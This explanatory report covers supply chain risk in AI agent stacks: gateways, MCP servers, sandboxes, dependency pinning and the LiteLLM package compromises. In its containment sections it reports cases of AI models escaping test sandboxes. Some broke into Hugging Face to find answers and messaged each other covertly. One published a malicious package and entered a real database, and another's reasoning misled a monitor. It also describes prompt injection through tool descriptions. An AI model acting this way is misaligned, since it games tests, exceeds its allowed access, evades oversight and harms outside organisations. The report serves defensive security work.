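# Supply chain risk in the software that runs and contains AI agents

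## What software runs and contains an AI agent, and where does it come from?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and other software carries it out. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent more fully as a system built on a language model that takes in information, keeps state over many turns, makes plans, and changes its surroundings by calling tools or communicating with other agents. The model produces only output such as text. Ordinary software feeds the model its instructions, runs the commands the model writes, stores passwords and keeps records. The agent stack is all the software outside the model that runs an agent, connects it to tools and limits what it can do.

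Few organisations write much of their own agent stack. They download it, often from people they have never met, and those downloads pull in components written by others. A supply chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victims through software they chose to trust, such as a tampered release of a real package. Such an attack can do more harm in an agent stack because the stack also provides containment, which means the limits that software outside the model enforces, including isolation, restricted credentials, network limits, approval of tool calls, and logging. A tampered component can weaken those limits even if the model behaves well. A limit's trusted computing base is the set of components that must all work correctly for the limit to hold, and it is often larger than the people relying on the limit realise.

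### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks a company's support agent to find out why last night's invoice export failed and write the cause in a ticket. This hypothetical agent is made of standard parts.

The request first reaches the orchestrator, the framework that runs the agent's loop. The orchestrator assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each available tool. It sends the prompt to a model, carries out any tool calls in the reply, adds the results to the conversation and repeats until a reply contains no tool calls. Developers can choose among many ready-made frameworks. *ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 51 popular ones for Python alone. An orchestrator holds the whole conversation, including any confidential material the tools return, and at least one key for reaching a model. In simple set-ups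 it also holds the credentials for every tool, because everything runs as one program.

In a larger organisation, the prompt then goes to a gateway, a service through which all the organisation's agents call models. LiteLLM, an open-source example, offers a single address for more than 100 model providers. It gives each user or team a virtual key with its own budget and list of permitted models, applies content filters, records the cost, and forwards the request to the provider. If a virtual key leaks, an administrator can cancel that one key, but the gateway's own secrets give much wider access. *End-to-end key management with LiteLLM*, from the hosting company mittwald, describes a set-up in which one container receives the master key for administering the gateway, the upstream provider's key and the database password. LiteLLM also comes as a wrapper, a library that an application loads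 directly to get a common interface to different models. An application that uses the wrapper without a gateway has to hold the real provider keys itself.

The model now receives the prompt. It needs no keys and cannot open a file. Its output names a tool and the arguments for it, in this case a tool that reads export logs. The orchestrator has to turn that output into an action.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in late 2024. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host and the MCP servers that offer tools or data. In this example, the host is the application containing the orchestrator. Inside it, a separate client handles the connection to each server. The host enforces security policy and obtains the user's consent. It keeps the full conversation and sends each server only what that server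 needs. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) also places the approval of tool calls in the host, which intercepts a request, such as one to delete a file, and passes it on only after a user or a policy has approved it. The paper describes human approval there as the primary, and often the only, line of defence against the risks of agents. The server then uses its own credentials to carry out the call. In this example, one MCP server has a login for the file store and another has one for the ticket system.

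Some MCP servers are remote services, and others run on the user's machine. The host starts a local server as a subprocess, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). Unless someone adds a sandbox, that subprocess has the same privileges as the program that launched it, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises client developers to warn their users about this. This weakens the rule that servers should not see the whole conversation. Even if the host leaves the conversation out of its messages, a local server with the user's privileges may be able to read the saved conversation from the disk.

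The export log is long, so the model writes a short script to search it. The orchestrator runs the script in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine. The sandbox needs the log file and perhaps some network access, and ideally no secrets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of how the company built its hosted agent service, explains why. The first version of the service put the loop, the sandbox and the log in one container, so code that the model wrote ran beside the credentials. An attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment, and could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions.

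Anthropic's engineers moved the credentials rather than issuing tokens with narrower powers, which would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token. For custom tools, a vault outside the sandbox stores the tokens, and a proxy fetches the right one and calls the external service. The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the harness, never receives the tokens either. This design still requires trusting the proxy and the vault, but they are much smaller targets than an environment full of code written during the task.

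Each of these steps leaves an entry in a log. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an append-only record of every model call, tool call and result, from which an engineer can reconstruct a whole run. A log doesn't need credentials to work, but it may end up storing them, for example when a tool returns a password. In Anthropic's design, the harness writes the entries, so a tampered harness could leave some out.

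### Packages, versions and releases

Users get most of these components as packages. A package is a bundle of code with a name, a version number and a list of the other packages it needs. Developers download packages from a package registry, a public service such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Gateways and sandboxes often come as container images instead, with packages already inside them. Users connect to a remote MCP server without downloading it, and they generally cannot tell what software it runs.

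A dependency is a component that another component needs. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) separates direct dependencies, which a project declares itself, from transitive ones, which are included only because another dependency needs them. Arafat resolved the full dependency trees of 50 popular projects in each of ten ecosystems. The Python projects had an average of 4.2 direct and 6.1 transitive dependencies. The npm projects averaged 30.9 and 52.8, though these figures include tools that only a package's own developers need. Some packages have very long dependency chains. *PyPitfall* (2025) reports a PyPI package with 117 dependencies spread over 23 levels.

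In a small invented dependency tree for the support agent, the developers specify three packages, each at an exact version. Each package has its own requirements for the packages it depends on.

```
support-agent
├── orchestrator      exactly 4.2.0
│   ├── schema-checker    2.0 or later, below 3
│   │   └── type-helper       any version
│   ├── task-queue        exactly 1.8.1
│   │   └── clock-tools       1.0 or later
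│   └── http-client       3.1 or later
├── model-wrapper     exactly 1.9.3
│   ├── http-client       (same copy)
│   │   ├── url-parser        2.4 or later
│   │   └── certificates      any version
│   └── token-counter     exactly 0.7.0
└── web-reader        exactly 2.5.1
    ├── http-client       (same copy)
    └── html-parser       exactly 5.0.2
        └── text-decoder      1.3 or later
```

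The developers named three packages, but the installer fetches thirteen. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components, should include all thirteen.

On Monday the developers test the agent, which includes url-parser 2.4.6. On Tuesday at 10:00 someone who has stolen a maintainer's password publishes url-parser 2.4.7 with hostile code. At 11:00 the company's server rebuilds the agent from scratch, and the installer picks 2.4.7 because it is the newest version that satisfies "2.4 or later". Nobody at the company has reviewed that release. The developers' own file lists the same three exact versions as on Monday, and url-parser is not among them. The registry removes the release at 13:00, which makes the exposure window three hours. Once the rebuilt agent starts, url-parser runs in the same process as the orchestrator and can read whatever the orchestrator can, including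 its key for the gateway.

With a lock file, Tuesday's rebuild would have installed 2.4.6 again. A lock file records the exact version chosen for every package in the tree, usually with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file's contents change. OpenClaw's *npm shrinkwrap*, a documentation page for a self-hosted agent, likens one kind of lock file to "a receipt for the dependency tree". Fixing a dependency in this way is called pinning. If a dependency is pinned only to a version number, the installer accepts whatever file the registry supplies under that number. Pinning to a hash makes the installer reject a substituted file. Neither kind of pin protects a developer who refreshes the lock file at 11:30 on Tuesday and writes the hostile version into it.

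Library authors have decent reasons to leave version ranges open. An open range lets bug fixes and security fixes through without anyone editing a file. Pinning exact versions can also cause conflicts, because a Python environment normally holds one copy of each package, so an installer cannot satisfy two libraries that require different versions of a third. It therefore makes more sense to pin exact versions in the application at the top of the dependency tree, but whether developers do so depends partly on their tools. Arafat lists lock files as the default for npm but not for PyPI, so the developer of a Python agent has to take an extra step to get one.

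That step matters because agent frameworks often specify their dependencies loosely. Huang and colleagues found that, of 1,223 dependency specifications in the 51 frameworks they studied, 35.0% fixed an exact version and 25.5% set no version limit. Of the 51 frameworks, 38 require the same data-checking library, pydantic. Huang and colleagues were mainly worried about accidental breakage, but a malicious pydantic release could reach installations without a lock in the same way.

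For its *release performance sweep*, the OpenClaw project installed successive releases of its agent into fresh directories, with install scripts switched off, and counted the packages on disk. The February 2026 release installed 645 packages, release 2026.5.27 from May installed 371, and the development version installed 314. The count fell partly because the project moved connectors for Slack, WhatsApp and other services out of the core, so people who use those connectors still install their dependencies. The *openclaw* entry in the package index DepScope lists 55 direct dependencies for the slightly later release 2026.6.8. The two counts cover different releases, but they suggest that well over half of the packages a user installs are not direct dependencies of OpenClaw.

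Figures for other frameworks are rougher. *A Lightweight Modular Framework for Constructing Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists more than 50 dependencies for LangChain, more than 40 for AutoGen and more than 20 for CrewAI. The paper presents a lighter competitor to all three.

OpenClaw's experience also shows that a lock file may protect a project's developers but not its users. In May 2026 the project began shipping a lock file in its npm package so that users would get the same dependency tree the developers had reviewed. npm version 12 then dropped support for these lock files. According to OpenClaw's *Dependency locking*, the project now keeps a lock file with its source code, where reviewers can see every change to transitive dependencies, but doesn't publish one. When a user installs the main package, the installer resolves the dependencies again and may choose newer versions than those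 under review. Most of OpenClaw's plugins avoid this problem by including their dependencies in their own packages.

The release pipeline is the automated system that takes a project's source code, then tests, builds and signs the software and publishes it to the registry. It is one of the most sensitive systems a project has because it needs permission to publish under the project's name. It also has its own dependencies. OpenClaw, for example, keeps separate lock files for two command-line tools that its release automation uses. A tampered tool in a pipeline can alter the published file without changing the source code. SLSA, a framework of graded requirements for how developers build software and record its origin, addresses this risk.

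### Malicious releases, vulnerabilities, misconfigurations and prompt injections

An agent may leak data because it contains a malicious package, a legitimate package has a flaw, a setting is wrong, or the agent read a web page with malicious instructions. People often confuse these causes, which require different fixes.

A malicious release is a version of a package that someone has deliberately put harmful code into. GitLab's *GMS-2026-68* (2026), an advisory of 31 March, concerns an unofficial npm package that carried OpenClaw's name. Several versions contained a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the machine. The trojan was linked to that day's attack on the JavaScript package axios. GitLab advises users to remove the package. Removal does not undo what the code has already done, so the owner of an affected machine should also replace every secret the code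 could have read.

A vulnerability is an unintentional flaw in a legitimate component. For example, the official OpenClaw could install plugin archives without enforcing a check that the files were intact, according to GitLab's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026). Such a flaw does harm only if somebody exploits it, and the usual fix is a newer version. Updating immediately fixes vulnerabilities sooner but also lets in malicious releases sooner. In OpenClaw's own release checks, a malware advisory against any package in the audited lock files stops publication, while a vulnerability advisory, however severe, produces a warning and is left for an ordinary update.

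A misconfiguration is a fault in how someone has set up the software, and it can occur even when every component is genuine and free of bugs. Model Context Protocol gives the example of an access token that covers all files, databases and administrative functions because the client requested every permission at the start. Anyone who steals that token gets the same access. Updating the software would not fix the problem, and an inventory of its components would not reveal it.

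Prompt injection is hostile text that the model follows as an instruction, and it can work even when the packages and settings have no faults. Gaire and colleagues describe it arriving in documents, emails and tool output. In the support agent, a customer could put an instruction in an invoice field, and the model would read it in the export log. There is no bad release to withdraw, but the operator can filter what the model reads and limit the damage by restricting what the agent can reach, as Anthropic did when it moved its tokens out of the sandbox.

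An attack can combine prompt injection with a malicious component. Chu describes an MCP server that hides instructions in its tool descriptions, causing the agent to send out sensitive data without any visible sign. The hidden instructions are a prompt injection, but they arrive through a component that somebody chose to connect. An operator who only filtered the text would leave the server connected, with whatever credentials it had.

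## How can a dependency undermine containment?

In the invented support agent, one of the thirteen packages, url-parser, has the seemingly minor job of splitting web addresses into their parts. It runs in the same process as the orchestrator, which holds certain tool calls until a person approves them, so a tampered url-parser could switch off that check. A package's purpose is therefore a poor guide to the damage it can do. It is more useful to ask which limits would fail if the package were compromised or malfunctioned.

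### The trusted computing base

The term "trusted computing base" dates from about 1980. The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1983 criteria for evaluating secure computers, defined it as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a system's security policy. A component is "trusted" if the policy depends on it, whether or not it is trustworthy. Software outside the base can be buggy or hostile without breaking the policy. For its higher ratings, the Orange Book required designers to keep inessential code out of the base so that the rest was simple enough to examine.

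The base for one of an agent's limits consists of the component that enforces the limit, everything that component needs to work correctly, everything those things need, and so on. For the approval check in the support agent, the base includes the orchestrator, the Python interpreter and the operating system. It also includes every package in the orchestrator's process, because Python puts no security barrier between packages that share a process. So html-parser is in the base for tool approval, even though its developers have probably never considered tool approval.

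The chance of receiving a malicious release grows with the number of packages. Suppose each package has a one in a thousand chance per year of delivering a malicious release to its user, independently of the others. With n packages, the chance of at least one malicious release in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1.3% for the support agent's thirteen packages and 27% for the 314 that OpenClaw's development version installed. The one in a thousand figure is invented, and real risks are not independent, since one stolen account may control dozens of packages. A process also may not load every package on the disk. Still, in a stack with hundreds of packages, the code that performs the check is a small part of what can go wrong.

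The base also includes software that never runs on the user's machine. Ken Thompson used the compiler as an example in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a Turing Award lecture published in 1984. A compiler translates the source code that programmers read into the machine code that computers run. Thompson described a tampered compiler that adds a hidden way in whenever it compiles the login program. When it compiles a new copy of itself, it adds the tampering to that copy too. The source code of both programs can then show no sign of tampering, and someone who reads all of it and rebuilds both programs with the tampered compiler still gets tampered programs.

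Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) reprints the moral of Thompson's lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust": "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Thompson added that he could have used an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode instead of a compiler, and that tampering gets harder to detect at lower levels. A post excerpted in inks' *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) describes the lecture's topic as supply chain security, a term nobody used at the time. In an agent stack, the release pipeline could, like Thompson's compiler, insert malicious code that doesn't appear in the source.

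Taken literally, Thompson's moral rules out nearly all computing. A later doctoral dissertation, mentioned in a note on an annotated copy of his lecture, offers a more practical answer. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. Tampering shows up as a difference unless both compilers carry the same tampering, so the tester doesn't have to trust either one completely but does have to assume that they haven't failed in the same way. Many defences in an agent stack rely on a similar assumption.

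### Isolation

A sandbox is usually a container or a virtual machine. A container is a set of ordinary processes that the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, isolates from everything else. A container runtime sets up this isolation. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware provided by a virtual machine monitor. Engineers generally consider virtual machines the stronger barrier because code in a container makes requests directly to the host's kernel, but both depend on that kernel. If the kernel, the runtime or the monitor is faulty, code in the sandbox may reach the host, where it may find other users' sandboxes and the software that manages them.

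runc is the container runtime inside Docker and many other products. One of its developers, Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, announced three flaws that could each let an attacker break out of a container completely. Each scored 7.3 out of 10 for severity, and Sarai expected much higher scores from the point of view of networked systems such as Docker and Kubernetes. The maintainers told vendors on 16 October 2025 and published fixed versions 20 days later. An attacker had to influence how the container started, so people who ran only images from sources they had verified were not exposed.

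The backup defences were weaker than they looked because they also depended on runc. Linux has two common systems for restricting what a process may do, AppArmor and SELinux, and each would by default have blocked one of the three flaws. But runc applies these systems' labels to the container, and another of the flaws let an attacker interfere with that step. Switching to a different runtime might not have helped either, since Sarai understood that two alternatives, crun and youki, had similar flaws.

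A later runc flaw was much less serious. Sarai (2026), in *CVE-2026-41579*, scored it 3.3 because a malicious image could make only limited changes to the host's files. The maintainers announced it in June 2026 with fixed versions and gave vendors no advance notice because they judged that the threat didn't justify it. Docker's users were safe because Docker prepares images in a way that blocks the problem, but people who ran runc under Podman or containerd needed the update.

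Virtual machine software has also had flaws. Firecracker, Amazon's open-source virtual machine monitor, comes with a companion program, the jailer, as a second line of defence if someone escapes from the virtual machine. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a January bulletin that Amazon's cloud division marked as important, describes a flaw in the jailer that could allow files on the host to be overwritten. In April, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Firecracker itself, which Anthropic had reported. It could let an administrator inside the virtual machine crash the monitor or, under extra conditions, run code on the host. The Linux vendor SUSE rates this flaw as important. It affects only an optional feature, AWS had fixed versions ready when it published the bulletin, and none of AWS's own services were vulnerable.

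Docker Sandboxes is made for AI agents, and supports Claude Code, Codex and Gemini among others (Docker, 2026). According to The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026), a flaw allowed hostile code in a sandbox to read and change files on the host Mac outside the folder the user had chosen to share. Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) gives severity scores of 9.4 for this flaw and 8.7 for a related one, and dates the release that fixed both to 7 September. Nobody had reported an attack using either flaw.

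All these products depend on the Linux kernel or a similar one. In May, AWS (2026) began publishing patching schedules for a family of Linux flaws that could let a local user gain higher privileges, a particular concern where containers share the host's kernel. A flaw called PwnEscape followed in October. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes how a virtual machine could use it to read the host's memory in sandboxes that the hosting company Vercel was running for customers. Researchers ran code on the host only in laboratory tests.

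All of these flaws were mistakes in genuine software. They give an idea of what a tampered runtime or kernel could do, because whoever tampered with it would already have the access that these flaws only made possible. They are a poor measure of how often sandboxes fail in use, since the number of advisories depends partly on how hard people look.

A larger weakness is that much of the agent stack runs outside the sandbox. The sandbox confines the script that the model wrote to search the export log, but not the orchestrator, the gateway or a local MCP server launched normally. If the script installs a malicious package, that package can steal only what is inside the sandbox as long as the isolation holds, but a malicious url-parser in the orchestrator is outside the sandbox from the start. The orchestrator also sets which folders the runtime shares with each sandbox, so a malicious package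 there could share the whole disk without exploiting a flaw in runc.

### Credentials

Whether a credential limit holds depends on the component that stores the credential, which controls who can read it, and the service that accepts the credential, which controls what it gives access to.

If the gateway is compromised, the attacker gets its secrets immediately, however good the sandbox is. The harm can also outlast the bad release, because a thief can keep using a stolen key from another machine until somebody cancels it. With the master key, a thief could also issue new virtual keys, so cancelling one team's key would not stop them.

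The services that accept the credentials still limit what those credentials can do. If the file store's login can only read export logs, someone who steals it can do no more than that. The file store does not depend on the gateway's packages, so this restriction holds even if every control inside the company's agent stack fails.

With Anthropic's vault and proxy, the orchestrator no longer has to be trusted to keep the tokens for custom tools secret, but it still has to be trusted to use them properly. A compromised orchestrator could still send the proxy a request for a call that the user never wanted, and the proxy would attach the right token. The damage would at least stop once the operator shut the orchestrator down, because the attacker would have no copy of the token.

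### Network limits

An agent's operator can use network limits, usually enforced by a firewall or an outbound proxy, to contain failures elsewhere. If url-parser steals a key but the process can connect only to the gateway, the attacker has trouble getting the key out. A faulty or malicious proxy removes that protection by allowing other connections, and the harm then spreads beyond the sandbox to whatever those connections reach. Most agents also need a few permitted connections, and the service at the other end of each becomes part of the trusted computing base.

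A vulnerability in a dependency can give a model a way out of its sandbox. In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the models sometimes needed packages, so the sandboxes could reach OpenAI's own installation of Artifactory, a JFrog product that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that the models had found a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory, used it to reach the internet, and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Nobody had tampered with Artifactory, but the network limit depended on its security.

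OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that the agents eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines, so they had reached the systems that ran the sandboxes. They had also been leaving one another messages in Artifactory, although most of them were supposed to work alone. The limits on internet access and on contact between agents both depended on this shared service, and both failed.

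Time to patch is hard to measure because it depends on which event starts the count. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. But OpenAI dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May. It rebuilt Artifactory in early July after the agents' activity had caused an outage, and the agents soon found another way through. An alert on 19 July led to the investigation that uncovered the activity. JFrog's figure must therefore count from a late point in this sequence. The patch may well have been quick, but for most of the period nobody who could order one understood what was happening.

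OpenAI has since built network controls intended to prevent unauthorized internet access even if one sandbox or supporting service is compromised. An agent would then have to defeat two components. As with runc and its security labels, the benefit depends on whether the second component is independent of the first.

An agent can also get round a network boundary that is working correctly. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, point out that an agent connected to several MCP servers may bridge networks that a firewall keeps separate. The firewall permits each connection, and the agent copies data from one to another.

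### Tool approval

Errico and colleagues note that MCP specifies how hosts and servers communicate but does not enforce authentication, authorisation or access control. A server that receives a request to close a ticket therefore can't normally check whether a person approved it. A malicious package inside the host can skip the approval step, or show the user a harmless action and send a different one. Either way, the package can affect the ticket system, or whatever else the tool controls, without breaking out of a sandbox.

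Even a host with no malicious code can mislead people, because it relies on the server's description of each tool. If that description is false, someone who approves what looks like a search has approved a different action.

Adding another checker can enlarge the base. The guardrails-ai library, which checks model inputs and outputs, has itself suffered a package compromise. If such a library runs in the orchestrator's process, the operator gains a check but must also trust all of the library's dependencies. Errico and colleagues suggest a gateway as a single point for enforcing policy. A gateway is easier to examine than the settings on every employee's machine, but it becomes part of the base for nearly every limit the company has.

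A rule in the target system is better protected. If the ticket system doesn't allow the agent's account to delete anything, a tampered host cannot delete tickets, whatever it shows the user. Such a rule can block all deletions, but it cannot determine whether the employee intended a particular one.

### Logging

A hostile package in the orchestrator can forge log entries or omit them. Append-only storage protects entries once they arrive, but it can't restore entries the orchestrator never sent. The false or missing entries delay the company's response because it doesn't know which keys to replace, and the attacker has longer to use them.

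Separate records can help expose a tampered orchestrator, just as a second compiler can help expose a tampered compiler. The model provider and the gateway each count requests, and the ticket system keeps its own history. A tampered orchestrator can falsify its own log but not the provider's bill. An investigator who compares these records may find calls that the orchestrator never logged, unless the attacker has also compromised the other systems.

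Complete logs don't help if nobody acts on them. One of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled the Artifactory outage in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Errico and colleagues add that logging may miss an attack that resembles normal use. An attacker who makes ordinary requests with a stolen key would fit that description.

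Chu's survey divides the agent stack into seven layers and offers a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a filter on the model's input will not detect a tampered package. The theorem applies only to attacks that stay within one layer, and real attacks often don't. The thief who takes a key through url-parser still has to send it somewhere, and a network control may detect that. The theorem also covers only detection, and a firewall can limit the damage from a package even if it cannot recognise the package as malicious.

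### Containment that failed without a compromised package

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were asked to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's machine and were told that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had given them access, and they attacked real systems that they came across.

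The same outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), identifies the partner as Irregular and attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Unlike OpenAI's models, Anthropic's did not have to exploit a flaw to get out. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. Better packages would have made no difference, but a simple check of the internet connection before the tests might have prevented all four incidents.

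The earliest incident dates from January 2026, but Anthropic began searching the existing records of these runs only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed anything.

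In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 carried out a supply chain attack by publishing a malicious package on PyPI to attack its fictional target. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials during the installation, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. The scanner's isolation may have worked, but the sandbox contained credentials that gave access to a database outside it.

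In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they reached was part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the PyPI run one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the run the model clearly drew that conclusion from about 1%. In reruns, further hints that the internet was real barely changed what the model did, though an unambiguous statement stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Anthropic warns that reruns cannot fully reproduce the original conditions. METR, which evaluates AI models, is investigating independently.

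The statement "you have no internet access" in the prompt was false and did nothing to restrict the model's access. It also gave the model a reason to dismiss what it saw. In Anthropic's simulation of the incident, newer models still took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour. A different set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. These monitors were genuine and working as intended, but they relied on reasoning written by the agent they were supposed to check.

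Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model did not have to get past any network restrictions.

### Agents that escape and attackers who want keys

None of these five incidents involved an agent escaping through a package that someone had tampered with. In OpenAI's, which came closest, the agent escaped through a dependency that was faulty, but nobody had planted anything in it. In Anthropic's four incidents, the way out was a connection that should have been closed.

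Outside attackers seeking credentials carried out the known compromises of packages in agent stacks, including those of LiteLLM. They had little reason to interfere with an agent's approval checks or free it from its sandbox, because they could already copy the keys, and going further would have taken extra work and might have attracted attention. These attacks are therefore weak evidence about how often anyone will try to sabotage containment for its own sake, but much better evidence that outsiders can get their code into the components that enforce containment. Doing so gives an attacker most of the access needed for sabotage.

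## What happened when a gateway between agents and models was compromised?

Attackers put malicious code into official releases of LiteLLM twice in 2026, on 24 March and 21 October. Both times the code stole credentials from machines that installed those releases. In March the attackers got the project's publishing credentials through a tampered security scanner and uploaded their own versions to PyPI. LiteLLM then rebuilt its release pipeline. In October an attacker took control of the new pipeline and used it to build, sign and publish the malware.

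### Why one gateway can hold every key

Without a gateway, a company running ten agents that may each call models from four providers could have forty copies of provider keys to look after. A gateway keeps the four provider keys in one place, and the agents hold only virtual keys. DevToCash's *Run a LiteLLM Proxy on Kubernetes as the LLM Gateway* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends this set-up partly because an administrator can then switch an agent to another model without changing the agent.

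LiteLLM's gateway stores the keys for providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock in a database, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users. An intruder on that server gets the provider keys for every model account the gateway uses. The gateway's budgets and lists of permitted models don't limit how the intruder uses those keys, because the intruder can call the providers directly.

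LiteLLM also offers gateways for MCP servers and for agents, so a company that uses all of them entrusts even more credentials to one project.

A gateway can leak keys without a malicious release. Six days before the March attack, LiteLLM recorded an incident in which its logs could include API keys in plain text. This happened when a custom guardrail, a filter that checks requests, returned the whole request for logging. Administrators with access to the spending logs and anyone with access to the company's monitoring system could then read the keys.

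### March: the scanner in the release pipeline

LiteLLM's release pipeline ran Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. In late February, a group called TeamPCP exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own pipeline and stole a privileged access token, according to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* (2026). The Trivy team disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials. But Akamai (2026) reports that on 19 March TeamPCP used a token it had stolen three weeks earlier, so the team must have missed at least one working credential.

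Projects that used Trivy then downloaded and ran the attackers' code. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* lists LiteLLM and KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx, among the projects compromised this way.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains how the scanner obtained the publishing credentials. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a known version, so it picked up the tampered one. Every step of the pipeline also ran in a shared environment. The passwords for publishing to PyPI and the Docker registries were stored there as ordinary settings, so the scanner could read them even though it did not need them.

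The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, and the company found no malicious code in the main branch of its source. Someone who carefully read that source on GitHub would therefore have seen nothing wrong. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, highlights this kind of mismatch between a project's source and its published package. It puts LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month.

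LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) initially suggested that someone might have compromised a maintainer's PyPI account. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 2 April, attributes the releases to an API token exposed through Trivy, which matches Dholakia and Jaff's later explanation.

The malware collected passwords and access keys for cloud services, databases and other machines. Datadog Security Labs advised assuming that all credentials on any machine or build job that had installed either version had been stolen. It also told investigators to look for signs that the attackers still had access.

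LiteLLM's official Docker image, which many organisations use to run the gateway, was unaffected because its build uses pinned dependencies and did not draw on the malicious PyPI packages. LiteLLM's hosted service was also unaffected. The attack threatened people who installed the Python package without pinning its version, whether to run a gateway or to use LiteLLM as a wrapper. Some may never have chosen LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it as a transitive dependency.

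According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, a researcher watching TeamPCP's Telegram channel that morning saw the group boast of a large supply chain attack and hint at a project with more than 35,000 stars on GitHub. Another researcher worked out that the project was LiteLLM.

### How long were the March releases available?

LiteLLM says the releases were available for about 40 minutes, while Xcitium's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Breach* (2026) says roughly three hours. The best available figure comes from PyPI, which quarantined the releases 2 hours and 32 minutes after they were uploaded. PyPI received its first report of malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when LiteLLM's 40 minutes would already have ended.

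The download numbers also support the longer window. PyPI estimates that people and automated systems normally install some version of LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. That rate gives about 68,000 installs in 40 minutes, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone. Over 152 minutes, it gives about 258,000 installs. The malicious downloads are 46% of that, which agrees with PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installs took whatever version was newest.

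For people checking their own machines, LiteLLM gives a more cautious range of 10:39 to 16:00 UTC. By 16:00, LiteLLM and PyPI had finished deleting the packages.

The number of victims could be lower or higher than the 119,000 downloads. A build server may download the same package many times in a day, and security companies download new releases to inspect them. But a company that keeps its own copies of packages may download a release once and install it on hundreds of machines.

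Thirteen users reported the package to PyPI, which says their reports sped up its response. Three days later, TeamPCP compromised the Python package of Telnyx, a telephone services company. This time, PyPI quarantined the package automatically, but only after trusted users noticed and reported the problem. The malicious releases stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

### What the figure of 2,500 organisations counts

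In August, news reports said that the March attack had reached more than 2,500 organisations and around 434,000 build pipelines. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026), by a blogger who covered the attack at the time, traces both numbers to an 11 August report by the security company CloudSEK. CloudSEK had reconstructed a dataset from stolen material that the attackers left in public.

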